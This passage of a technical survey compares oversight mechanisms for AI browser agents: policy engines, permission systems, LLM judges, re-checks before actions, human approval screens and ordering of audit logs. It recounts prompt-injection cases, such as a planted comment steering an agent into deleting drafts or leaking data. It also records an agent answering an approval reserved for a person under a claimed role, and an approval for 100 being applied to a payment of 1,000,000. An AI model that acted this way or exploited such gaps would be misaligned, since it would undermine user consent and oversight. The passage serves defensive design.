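To separate those two posts, the engine needs a record of what went into each. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to the later events that may depend on it. Its policies are written in Datalog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, and the engine derives everything that follows from those facts and rules.

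A rule that Palumbo and colleagues use against leaks by email can be adapted to the forum. In the version below, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
Tainted(x) :- FromStranger(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Private(x) :- FromMailbox(x).
Private(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Private(y).
Deny(a)    :- PublicPost(a), Tainted(a), Private(a).
```

In one example, event 3 is the text of an email, event 5 is the forum page with the planted comment, and event 6 is the post that the agent proposes. The engine starts with four facts: event 3 came from the mailbox, event 5 came from a stranger, event 6 is a public post, and event 6 depends on both of the others. The fourth rule marks the post as private and the second marks it as tainted, so the last rule denies it. Because the second and fourth rules are recursive, they also apply to longer chains, such as when the agent first summarises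 an email and then translates the summary.

Datalog suits this job because evaluation always ends and the same facts always give the same answer. FORGE judges an action only after the engine has received all the events the action may depend on. If FORGE denies the action, it returns the reasons to the agent, which can then try something else.

FORGE cannot determine which parts of its input a language model used, so it links each message to everything in the conversation the model received, as if the message depended on all of it. This is the safer assumption, because extra links may block too much, but a missing link would let a leak go undetected. For a single agent with one long conversation, however, the result is again coarse. After the agent has read the mailbox and the forum, even the question about the backlight counts as tainted and private. The graph is more precise when several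 agents work in parallel, because an event in one agent's conversation affects another agent only if some message connects them.

SOPGuard tries to judge an action by where its text came from. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for the page's origin. Whenever the agent produces a new response, SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which stored items the response draws on, and adds their labels to the response. An average of figures from two sites therefore carries both sites' labels. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin, and if any label differs, it holds the action for the user's approval. For example, if an agent posting a question about a backlight included a home address from the user's mailbox, the post would carry the mailbox's label and be held. The question without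 the address should go through.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* measures how well models label each result with the origins it came from. It scores the overlap between a model's labels and those of human annotators, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every number of origins from two to ten, and GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 up to eight. Labelling every result with the origins of all the pages visited scored far lower and would have interrupted users constantly.

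These scores are good, but they show how well a model labels when an attacker doesn't control its output. The model that assigns the labels has also read the attacker's page. If the attacker can choose the model's output, as Zverev and colleagues assume, the labels are no safer than the actions. An attacker who can make the agent post an address might also make it label the address as coming from the forum. FORGE's links are cruder, but text on a page cannot remove them.

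### Limiting what the agent can read

A policy can also intervene earlier by limiting what an agent reads, since the agent can't leak information it has never read. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) applies permissions to parts of a web page. Each permission pairs a resource, such as "October 2026" in a calendar, with an operation, such as reading or creating. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read a year includes its months and days.

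To check an access, AC4A takes the resources that the access needs and subtracts, one by one, those that the user has granted. It allows the access only if nothing remains. If an agent needs October and November but has permission only for October, November remains, so AC4A denies the access. The user's dashboard shows the missing part, and the user can decide whether to grant it.

For web pages, a configuration file links page elements to resources and operations. AC4A hides any element the agent lacks permission for before the agent receives the page, and it repeats the check whenever the page or the permissions change. In Sharma and Grossman's demonstration with a tic-tac-toe game, the agent may play freely, but the list of past games and the buttons for deleting them each require a permission. Real sites can change the internal names of elements between visits, so the file can identify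 elements by more stable features, such as the text on a button. It can also extract values from the page, such as the month a calendar is displaying.

The agent can see and use any element that no entry in the file matches. Sharma and Grossman consider this practical because most of a page consists of headings, logos and navigation. But it makes "allow" the default verdict, which has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. If the shop adds a "Buy now" button that the file does not mention, the agent can click it. Hiding elements also can't prevent every inference. In Sharma and Grossman's example, an agent is allowed to read only this week's calendar, but it sees that a meeting repeats weekly and so learns something about next week.

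Google's Chrome works with whole sites instead of page elements. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that gives each task two sets of origins: those the agent may only read, and those where it may also click and type. A component called a gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. If a page contains a frame, such as an advertisement, from an origin outside both sets, the browser does not pass the frame's content to the model. The agent also needs approval to open a new origin. A web address composed by the model can carry private data, so a fixed check restricts these addresses to known, public ones.

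Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent may both read and act, without the read-only set. Parker explains that the right balance was hard to find before Google saw how the restrictions interacted with users' real tasks, and that Google would tune the design.

Even the full design would allow the leak in the forum example, because the task needs both the mailbox and the forum, and data may flow from any origin the agent can read to any origin where it can write. Origin sets protect the user's bank and medical records, which have nothing to do with the task. SOPGuard would interrupt this transfer, but it doesn't limit which sites the agent visits.

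### Language models as judges

All of these rules depend on someone anticipating what might go wrong. A second language model can instead check whether an action makes sense for the task. In Chrome, a model called the User Alignment Critic reviews each action the main model proposes and vetoes it if it does not serve the user's stated goal. After a veto, the main model receives feedback and makes a new plan. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

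An injection could mislead the judge as well as the agent. To guard against this, Chrome shows the critic only metadata about the proposed action and none of the unfiltered web content, so a planted comment can't reach the critic directly. The critic therefore knows less about the situation, though Parker points out that it also has the simpler job of approving or rejecting one action. It should easily veto a $400 keyboard. But it could easily approve the worthless $49 keyboard from the planted review, because the order matches the user's request and the critic never sees the review.

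Google also lets companies check agents' tool calls against semantic governance policies, a feature now in preview. These policies are rules written in ordinary language, and Google Cloud's command reference shows that an administrator can attach each one to particular MCP tools. A judge model compares every proposed tool call with these rules and, separately, with what the user asked for. If the call fails either check, the policy engine replaces the whole response from the agent's model with a denial message, so the agent never receives the tool call.

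Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes an example from Google. A finance team's agent can search files, send email and delete drafts, and its one policy allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. It also denies a call to delete a folder of drafts, which the agent makes after reading a planning document that contains hidden text instructing it to do so. The policy does not mention deletion, but the user never asked for it.

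The same call to delete drafts would have been acceptable if the user had requested it. Unlike the judge, a permission list would have to allow the deletion in both cases or in neither. Google Cloud's *semantic governance overview* gives a similar example, in which the user is authorised to see a credit report but the agent has no reason to open it.

Google's judge receives the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies. This gives it more context than Chrome's critic, but if the conversation includes documents the agent has read, an attacker's text may reach the judge too. The judge also lacks any fact that nobody has written down. For example, it can apply a rule that lasts until the earnings announcement only if the agent's instructions include the announcement's date.

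The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends in pieces while it is still generating them, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming. The verdicts may also vary because they come from a language model. Google recommends that companies review the verdicts in dry-run mode before enforcing them and keep their other controls.

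### Fixed rules against model judgement

Kaptein and colleagues object to this variability in principle. If the same action can get different verdicts in the same circumstances, an auditor cannot reproduce a decision from the log, and the organisation cannot promise that its policy will be followed. They would permit a model judge only as another step in the agent's path, with a fixed rule deciding what happens in response to its output.

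The case for the judge is that fixed rules need facts, and many of those facts are in ordinary language. Palumbo and colleagues had this problem when they translated an airline's customer-service policy into Datalog. One rule denies a booking that includes baggage unless the customer asked for bags. The rule is exact, but applying it requires reading the conversation to decide whether the customer asked. FORGE can call outside functions to supply such facts, including classifiers if the policy's author chooses to use them.

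A policy with fixed rules may still depend on a model's reading of a text. If the model supplies only one fact, such as whether the customer wanted bags, a mistake affects only the rules that use that fact, and the log can record the model's answer. If the model gives the whole verdict, it can also misjudge things that a fixed rule would have settled, such as whether $47.90 is less than $50.

OpenAgentFlow divides the work on this basis. An action passes through up to four stages:

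1. Fixed rules check the action's type, target and scope, and whether it is high-risk. They can allow the action, deny it, rewrite it or mark it for review.
2. Further fixed checks look for sensitive patterns in the payload and for values that came from a protected source.
3. A local check considers what the action means, and settles it if the meaning is clear and no rule has asked for review.
4. A stronger model gives the final verdict on the remaining actions, or escalates them.

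The first two stages alone gave the right result in 280 of 300 test cases of the kind the system's rules were meant to cover. Adding the model raised this to 282. Many of the remaining errors involved disguised sensitive values that the checks missed, or harmless numbers that resembled sensitive ones.

The model mattered more on a public benchmark of 1,220 proposed tool calls, 352 of them unsafe. Chen and colleagues compared the staged system with the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, judging every action by itself. The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages.

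| | Model judges everything | Staged system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| Safe actions wrongly stopped or changed | 99 of 868 | 17 of 868 |
| Unsafe actions missed | 5 of 352 | 12 of 352 |

The staged system sent only 502 actions to the model, including 346 of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues credit the higher accuracy to the staged design, because both arrangements used the same model. But the improvement came entirely from raising 82 fewer false alarms. The staged system missed seven more unsafe actions than the model alone, which more than doubled the number missed. Which arrangement is preferable depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. A user who has one in nine safe actions refused will soon turn the gateway off, but for bank transfers, the extra missed actions could matter far more than the interruptions avoided.

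Chrome combines a critic that judges every action with fixed rules for particular dangers. For example, the agent may not open listed banking and medical sites without the user's confirmation. These rules still apply when the critic makes a mistake.

### Who writes the policy

In a company, an administrator usually writes the rules that an agent's actions are checked against. This suits rules that apply to every task, such as where quarterly results may be sent. Compliance officers are rarely programmers, so Kaptein and colleagues propose a library of templates. The officer picks one, such as "require approval before this type of action", and fills in the details. But an administrator cannot foresee each task, so a company-wide policy will not include the rule in the keyboard example, that this user wants one keyboard for under $50 today.

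A website's developers know best what its buttons do. Meng and colleagues rely on them for the sitemaps in CELLMATE, and AC4A lets them label page elements with the resource each one exposes and the operation it performs. AC4A enforces these labels but cannot check that they are accurate. Sharma and Grossman assume that users already trust the sites they use, which is reasonable for a calendar provider but not for an unfamiliar shop an agent found through a search. Developers can define the actions that a policy refers to, such as "place an order", but they cannot decide how much the user wants to spend, so someone else has to set the limits.

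The third possible author is a language model. It can translate an existing document into formal rules, as FORGE does with policies in ordinary language. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation carries no guarantee, since the model may leave out a condition or invent one. They check it in both directions: every requirement in the original should have at least one rule, and every rule should have a basis in the original. They can also analyse the Datalog for contradictions and redundant rules before anyone enforces it. (A policy that passes these checks may still mean something other than its author intended.)

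A model can also write a policy for a single task from the user's request, which is the only practical way to set the $50 limit without asking the user to program it. Chrome's gating function does a version of this when it decides which sites a task needs. AC4A can also infer permissions from a request, and it offers several ways to handle a missing permission. The agent can ask the user for it or look for a way to proceed without it, or the system can propose the permission and wait for the user's consent. In the last mode, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, a model grants whatever the agent needs and the agent tries again until it succeeds. They state that this mode offers no security beyond a log of what happened.

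When a model writes the policy, an attacker may be able to influence it. A planted comment can't do so if the model works only from the user's request, before the agent has opened a page. But tasks change. A shop may send the agent to a payment company that nobody mentioned at the start, and the policy then has to be extended while the agent is already reading untrusted pages. Chrome lets the agent propose a new site but keeps web content away from the gating function, so the page can't directly influence whether the site is approved. In AC4A, the safest arrangement is for the user to create every permission by hand, which Sharma and Grossman acknowledge is also the least convenient.

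## Keeping the approved action and the executed action the same

A verdict applies to the action as the gateway described it, but the browser executes the action a little later. Suppose the gateway reads a total of $47.90 on the checkout page and allows the keyboard order. Before the click reaches the page, the shop updates the total to $479.00, or a button for a paid warranty moves to where "Place order" was. The same click now does something that nobody approved.

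Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. In the classic case, a Unix program checks that a user may access a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. The program can avoid this by opening the file first and checking the open file, which later changes to the name can't affect. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomicity for Agents* that a web page is harder to keep unchanged, because scripts, timers and server replies keep altering it and browsers offer no standard way to freeze it while an agent decides what to do. Each model decision typically takes 5 to 15 seconds. The gateway's check adds to that, and an action that needs a person's approval may wait for minutes.

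### How agents act on pages that have changed

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and on five real websites. The pages they built changed on a fixed schedule, after the agent had read them and before it acted. Some changes affected the layout, such as a subscription box that appeared over the link the agent was about to click. Others changed a value, as when a ticket price rose from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit. In the remaining cases, something expired, such as a one-time password.

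Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, including browser-use, passed all five layout cases because they select an element of the page instead of a point on the screen. If the button moves, their click follows it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails. But these three agents failed every case in which a value changed or something expired. For example, they clicked the correct button even though the price had changed.

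The test pages changed at the worst possible moment, so the results show how easily the fault occurs under those conditions but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The fault doesn't require an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, a late-loading advertisement covered part of the area an agent was about to click, and the click opened the advertisement.

### Reading the page again before acting

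Jiang and colleagues tested a remedy in which the system watches the page while the agent is deciding. When the agent reads the page, the system attaches two of the browser's built-in observers. One records changes to the page's elements, their text and certain attributes, such as whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the action, the system checks whether either observer has recorded a change. If so, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

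They added this check to a sample agent published by OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed every case without the check and none with it. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning.

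The drawback is that harmless changes also stop the agent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and live widgets can cause unnecessary pauses. A user might put up with this if the page has only ten seconds to change, but almost any shop's page will change somewhere while an order waits several minutes for approval. A gateway that holds actions therefore needs to compare only the details the verdict depended on.

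### Tying the verdict to a digest of the action

A digest is a short, fixed-length string that a function such as SHA-256 computes from data. The same data always gives the same digest, and in practice any change to the data gives a different one. The gateway can store the digest of the action it approved and check that the action about to run has the same digest.

For the keyboard order, the gateway could fill in this record from the checkout page:

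```json
{"action": "place_order", "button": "Place order",
 "currency": "USD", "deliver_to": "home address",
 "item": "keyboard", "quantity": 1,
 "shop": "https://shop.example", "total_cents": 4790}
```

The record needs a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and the amount in cents. Otherwise "$47.90" and "47.90 USD" would give different digests for the same order. The check then runs as follows, with invented and much shortened digests:

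1. The gateway computes the digest of the record, 8c1f, and sends the record to the policy engine, which allows the order.
2. The gateway stores a permit for digest 8c1f that is valid for 30 seconds and for one use.
3. When the click is ready to run, the gateway reads the page again and fills in a new record. The total is still 4790 cents and nothing else has changed, so the digest is again 8c1f.
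4. The gateway marks the permit as used and releases the click.

If the total has changed to $479.00, the new record contains 47900 and its digest is, say, d27a. No permit exists for d27a, so the gateway stops the click and sends the new record to the policy engine, which denies the order because it exceeds $50. A change to $48.50 would also stop the click, but the engine would allow the new order and issue another permit.

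For a simple rule such as the $50 limit, the gateway could apply the rule again to the second reading. The digest is more useful when the verdict came from a person or a judge model, because the gateway then has to request a new verdict only if something relevant has changed.

How much protection the digest gives depends on which data go into it:

| Change after the verdict | Digest of "click e12" | Digest of the order record | Digest of the whole page |
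|---|---|---|---|
| The total becomes $479.00 | Same, so the click runs | Different | Different |
| The button's label becomes "Add warranty" | Same, so the click runs | Different | Different |
| An advertisement refreshes | Same | Same | Different, so the order stops needlessly |

A digest of the agent's raw command can't reveal a price change, because the agent sends "click e12" whatever the price is. A digest of the order record covers only the fields in that record, so if the delivery address isn't one of them, a changed address would go unnoticed.

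The permit expires quickly, which limits how long the approval can be misused, and it works only once, so the agent can't use it to place the same order twice. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate with a similar sequence, which converts the proposed action into a standard form, checks that this exact effect is authorised, marks the permission as used in a ledger, and only then executes the action. CELLMATE, by Meng and colleagues, has an optional counter that lets a policy limit how many matching requests the browser may send.

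Two gaps remain. The first is the fraction of a second between the last reading of the page and the click. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close it by accepting an action together with a digest of the page details it depends on, and executing the action only if those details still match the digest. The second is between the page and the shop's server, which may charge a different amount from the one shown. No check in the browser can prevent that, but the bank can. Arslan (2026), whose paper *Janus* describes a system for controlling and recording agents' actions, including payments, cites a European rule under which any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the customer's authentication code. Under that rule, a customer's approval of $47.90 can't authorise a charge of $479.00.

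### Running one action at a time

Reading the page twice doesn't help if both readings are out of date. Suppose the agent changes the quantity to two keyboards and immediately clicks "Place order". The new total of $95.80 has not yet arrived from the server, so the gateway reads $47.90 both times and the digests match.

CELLMATE has this problem because it takes the total from the page. Meng and colleagues address it by starting each action only after all the effects of the previous one are complete. The browser can't always detect when they are complete, so the general solution needs support from the website. Amazon, for example, disables its checkout button while it recalculates the total. For other sites, the prototype puts a small proxy between the agent and the browser to space out rapid instructions that change something. This gives the page time to update, though a fixed delay could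 still be too short for a slow server.

### Holding an action for a person

When the verdict is to hold the action, the interval lasts as long as the person takes to answer. In agent-browser, a command that needs confirmation returns an identifier, which the program running the agent uses in a second command to confirm or deny the action. If no answer arrives within 60 seconds, agent-browser denies the action. It can also ask at the terminal, with the prompt "Allow? [y/N]". If there is no terminal, as in an automated pipeline, it denies the action at once, because text piped in from another program could otherwise count as a yes.

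Treating silence as a refusal follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. If silence counted as approval, an attacker would only have to wait until the user was away from the screen. But it also means that a user who takes a phone call comes back to an unfinished task.

The gateway must also control who can answer. The confirm command in agent-browser takes only the identifier, so whoever sets up the agent has to keep the agent from running it. Even with signed answers, Janus let an agent answer a question that the policy reserved for a person. In an outside reviewer's test, the agent used its own name and key and claimed the required role. Janus accepted the answer because it checked the claimed role but not whether the answerer was a person. Arslan has since changed the rules to require a person. Janus can also refuse an approval from whoever started the task, but it relies on a declared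 name, so Arslan says this check stops honest mistakes but not someone who gives a false name.

An approval means little if the request omits the details needed to judge the action. An early version of Janus asked checking programs to approve a payment without telling them the amount, so the two checkers in its example application had nothing to judge and approved everything. When a person gives the approval, it is safest to build the approval screen from the same record that the gateway uses for the digest. The person then sees the shop, the item and the $47.90 that the permit will cover, rather than the agent's description of what it is about to do.

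### How carefully people review requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval screen matters by dividing 80 volunteers between four versions. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In their main example, the user has said an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, and only the file's history shows that the request breaks the user's rule.

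| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but it took people more than twice as long to read. With the full log, half the decisions took longer than 38.6 seconds, which leaves little time to spare under a 60-second limit. The fourth screen stated the consequence in a sentence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It may be better than the log, but the study is too small to establish this. After adjustment, its unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's, with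 a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two screens did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The study was also short, and half its requests were unsafe, whereas a user at home may confirm a hundred harmless actions before a dangerous one comes up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

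Most of the evidence on such fatigue comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The study had no direct measure of the code's quality, but reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were looking less closely.

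Most of the figures on how people answer permission prompts come from Anthropic, which used them to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default in its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic test, described by the software site Hyrax, in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The account is second-hand, but the decline is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time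 pressure.

Some users stop answering approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. These reports show why a gateway should not ask about every click, though they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

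The system would do better to question the user only about actions such as placing the order. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of individual prompts, and infers that people read plans carefully. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. Still, a person who gets one question about a $47.90 purchase is more likely to read it than someone who has already confirmed every scroll and search.

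### An approval counted for a different payment

A person's careful answer gives no protection if the system applies it to a different action. Arslan found that Janus could do this, after it had passed every check in its own build process. Janus recorded each approval against a numbered attempt at a step, so that nobody could approve a future retry in advance. But it did not tie the approval to the proposal the person had considered, so the agent could declare a different amount under the same attempt number before the person answered.

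Arslan confirmed the fault with a test, which left four records in the log. The amounts are in the currency's smallest unit.

| Record | Amount | Finding if checked alone |
|---|---|---|
| The gate asks for approval | 100 | Correct, because this payment needs approval |
| The person approves, with the reason "ok for 100" | None, apart from the reason | Correct, because the answer belongs to this attempt |
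| The gate allows the payment | 1,000,000 | Correct, because this attempt has an approval |
| The agent prepares the payment | 1,000,000 | Correct, because the gate allowed this amount |

Janus's audit recomputes every verdict in the log from the facts recorded with it. Here the audit confirmed each verdict. The third record contained an amount of 1,000,000 and an approval for the current attempt, which were enough to allow the payment under the rules at the time. The fault lay in the difference between the first and third records, which the audit never compared. The log contained the reason "ok for 100", but no rule used it.

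The fault could also occur without a second declaration. Janus kept the pending proposal in memory, so a restart before the person answered would erase it. The approval would then apply to whatever amount the agent submitted next.

The fix stores the proposal in the state that Janus rebuilds from its log. After Janus requests approval, it rejects any later verdict on that attempt that concerns different facts, and it bases its decision on the stored proposal instead of asking the agent for the details again. It also rejects any new declaration while approval is pending, even after a restart. For older logs, the audit now compares the records and reports any change to the proposal.

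Arslan and later reviewers found five ways around this first fix. In one, a person approved a proposal that contained no facts, and the agent then ran the step with facts included. In another, the log accepted an answer before anyone had asked the question. In a third, a subtask could claim that the older rules still applied to it. A second change to the rules closed all five. Arslan notes that the underlying failure was already known as loopjacking, and that the paper describing it had warned against tying an approval only to a call's identifier when the call's arguments can still change.

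## Whether the log is written before or after the action

Arslan could trace the substituted payment because Janus had written the request, the approval and the verdict to its log before the payment ran. AgentWall writes its log after the action, as does Right to History, a system Arslan cites, whose paper describes the order as "the actor acts, the kernel records". Both orders produce a complete log when everything works. The results differ when the gateway crashes partway through an action, or when the action damages the log, like the command in the AEGIS example that deletes the audit_log table.

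### What a crash leaves behind

A gateway can order its work in three ways:

- **Execute, then log.** The browser clicks, the shop replies, and the gateway writes an entry that describes what happened.
- **Log in the background.** The gateway puts its entries in a queue in memory and carries on. A separate part of the program writes the queue to disk every so often.
- **Decision record first.** The gateway writes the decision record, waits until it is safely on disk, releases the click, and then writes the outcome record.

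If the machine that runs the gateway loses power during the keyboard order, the shop's server will still process any request it has received.

| When the power fails | Execute, then log | Log in the background | Decision record first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the decision, before the click | No order and no record | No order, and perhaps no record | No order, but a decision record with an unknown outcome |
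| After the shop receives the order, before its reply arrives | An order with no record | An order, but the queued decision record may be lost | An order, and a decision record with an unknown outcome |
| After the reply, before the last entry is on disk | An order with no record | An order, but both queued entries may be lost | An order, and a decision record with an unknown outcome |
| After the last entry is on disk | An order and a full record | An order and a full record | An order and a full record |

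An order with no record is the worst result because, when the machine restarts, the log contains no sign that the agent reached the checkout. An agent that starts the task again will then buy a second keyboard. With background logging, the result depends on when the program last emptied its queue, which nobody can tell from the log alone.

If the gateway writes the decision record first, every order that goes through has a record. But the log is the same in the first three rows of the last column, although the shop has an order in only two of them. The decision record therefore can't prove that the agent bought the keyboard. Whoever restarts the system can use it to see which order to check.

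Databases have long logged first too, in a method called write-ahead logging. *LogAct* (2026) explains that a database writes a description of each transaction to a log before changing the stored data, so that after a crash it can use the log to finish or reverse a half-completed change. The method relies on transactions having a fixed structure and known ways to redo and undo them, whereas an agent's actions can be almost anything and most have no predefined undo. A database also controls both its log and the stored data, while a gateway controls only the log because the order is stored in the shop's system.

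### Making an entry durable

A log entry is durable if it survives a crash. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory before copying it to the disk. If only the program crashes, the operating system will still save the data. If the machine loses power, any data not yet on the disk is lost. For an entry to survive a power loss, the program has to make the operating system force the data onto the disk, and wait for confirmation.

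One rule in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) is that the software running an agent should log actions with side effects before they run. Joshi's own software treats an entry as written once the operating system has it, so the entry survives a crash of the agent's program but may not survive a power failure. If the program stops unexpectedly during an action, it later marks the outcome as unknown, with a warning to check before repeating the action.

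Even a confirmation from the disk may be wrong. Arslan ran some of the Janus tests on a Mac, using a command that flushes everything the storage device is holding. Arslan ran others inside Docker Desktop, and warns that its virtual disk may confirm a flush it has not carried out.

Flushing takes time because the program has to wait for the hardware. If each flush took 5 milliseconds, a gateway that flushed every entry separately could write at most 200 entries per second. Group commit raises this limit by collecting the entries that arrive during one flush and writing them together in the next. With 50 entries per flush, the same disk could handle 10,000 per second. Each action still waits until its own entry is on disk, so batching doesn't weaken the protection. A background log also writes in batches, but it lets actions go ahead without waiting.

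Janus uses group commit. In Docker Desktop, with 64 programs writing at once, it recorded 83,765 events per second, and 99 per cent of writes finished within 0.97 milliseconds. With 256 programs, it recorded 195,393 events per second, and 99 per cent of writes finished within 3.06 milliseconds.

When an agent works alone, the gateway can't combine its log entries with those of other agents in a single flush, but it could write the outcome record of one action together with the decision record of the next. If the power failed after the first action but before that write, the log would show the action's outcome as unknown, a case the gateway has to handle anyway.

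For a user with one browser agent, speed is a poor reason to log afterwards, because logging first adds little delay. When Arslan had a language model process loan applications, Janus took a median of 81 to 126 milliseconds per application, depending on the version of the test, while the model took 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. In a separate test of single steps, run one at a time on an empty log, Janus added a median of 5.39 milliseconds between the proposal and the final commit. That delay grew to 65.90 milliseconds with 256 steps in progress at once, well over Arslan's budget of 25 milliseconds. Arslan found that most of the extra time went on bringing Janus's working copy of the data up to date with the log, rather than on writing entries.

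### Evidence before effect in Janus

Arslan calls the rule behind Janus "evidence before effect". Janus holds an action that needs a check until the record of the decision that permits it is durable. The rule applies most strictly to tools that the agent reaches through MCP. If the keyboard agent files its expense claim this way, the call goes through these steps:

1. A proxy in front of the expense tool intercepts the call, and Janus records what the agent proposes.
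2. Janus decides whether to allow the claim, using only facts in its log, and makes the verdict and the reasons for it durable.
3. The claim waits in the outbox, a holding area for approved actions, until the task it belongs to has committed.
4. The outbox writes a record that it is about to release the claim, and waits until that record is durable.
5. The proxy sends the claim to the expense tool.

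If Janus refuses the claim, the expense tool never receives it. The agent can't skip the log either, as long as it has no other route to the tool.

Janus also offers a Python library, which enforces less than the MCP path. The action is code in the agent's own program, and the library runs it only after the proposal and verdict have been durably logged and the checks due before execution have passed. But the program could ignore a refusal and run the code itself. If the action were a payment, the log would show it as refused, and only the bank's records would show that the money had left. The library also runs irreversible actions whose checks are all due after execution, whereas on the MCP path Janus rejects such plans at the start.

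All of Arslan's results with a real language model come from the library, so they don't show how the stricter path works with one. The outbox would also need some changes to suit a browser. An agent has to see the page that follows each click before choosing the next one, so a gateway couldn't hold the clicks until the shopping task was finished. It would have to treat each consequential click as a separate small task.

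### What the crash tests covered

Arslan tested the rule by killing Janus mid-task. The test suite has 14 scenarios, including a payment waiting in the outbox, a refused approval, a failed attempt to reverse an action, and two tasks competing for the same resource. At every point where a task changes state, the suite kills the component that coordinates the steps, restarts it, and compares the final result with that of an uninterrupted run. Arslan ran 13 of the scenarios in a single process, with 144 kills, and 13 through the separate background program that Janus normally uses, with 81 kills. Every task reached the same outcome as its uninterrupted run.

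A longer test, lasting a total of 72 hours, repeatedly killed the program that writes the log. The program recovered 81,033 times, and Arslan found no damage to the log.

These tests provide strong evidence about how Janus restarts but weaker evidence about power failures, because killing a program leaves the operating system running, and any data the operating system already holds will still reach the disk. Arslan has also run the long test only on a Mac, not on Linux.

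In a third test, Janus lost an entry. Janus can keep a copy of its log on a second machine, though in this test both copies ran on the same computer. Arslan killed the main program during a series of writes and switched to the copy, which accepted its first new entry after 185 milliseconds but was missing one of the 40 writes that Janus had already confirmed. If that write had been the decision record for an order, the order could have gone through with no record in the surviving log. A company that switches to a copy when a machine fails therefore can't rely on writing to one disk first. Its gateway would also have to wait until the copy has the entry, which takes longer.

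Arslan names three other designs that require the same order: Mnemosyne, Authority at Commit Time and Proof of Execution. Arslan did not find one that also uses a signed log and tests the order by killing the program that writes the log.

### Two other positions

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) also describes a system that writes the log before the action. Its agents keep their work and history in Git, the version-control software that programmers use. A single component writes each agent's log in short rounds. In each round it records any new messages and results, works out from the log what should happen next, and stores that decision before starting the tool or the call to the model. The tools run separately and return their results later, so a slow website doesn't hold up the log.

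If the process crashes, the next one reads the log, closes anything left open as if the user had interrupted it, and continues. This requires no special recovery procedure, which could itself contain mistakes. Eisenach and colleagues note that this recovers only the conversation. If the crash came between an action's effect and the record of its result, the outside service must still establish what happened or be able to accept the request again without repeating its effect.

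L3M also saves the old contents of a file before an agent's file tools change it, so it can reverse the change later, for example by restoring an invoice that the agent had overwritten. L3M can't recall anything that has left the machine, such as a request to a website.

NovaFabric, a system for recording what agents do, follows nearly the opposite rule. Arslan accurately quotes its requirement that capture "must never stall or fail the agent", which Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, makes one of the system's basic rules. If the local storage for new entries is full, or the service that collects them is unreachable, NovaFabric drops or summarises entries and the agent carries on. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that this leaves a partial record. NovaFabric also leaves signing, which is slow, to a later stage so that the agent does not have to wait for it.

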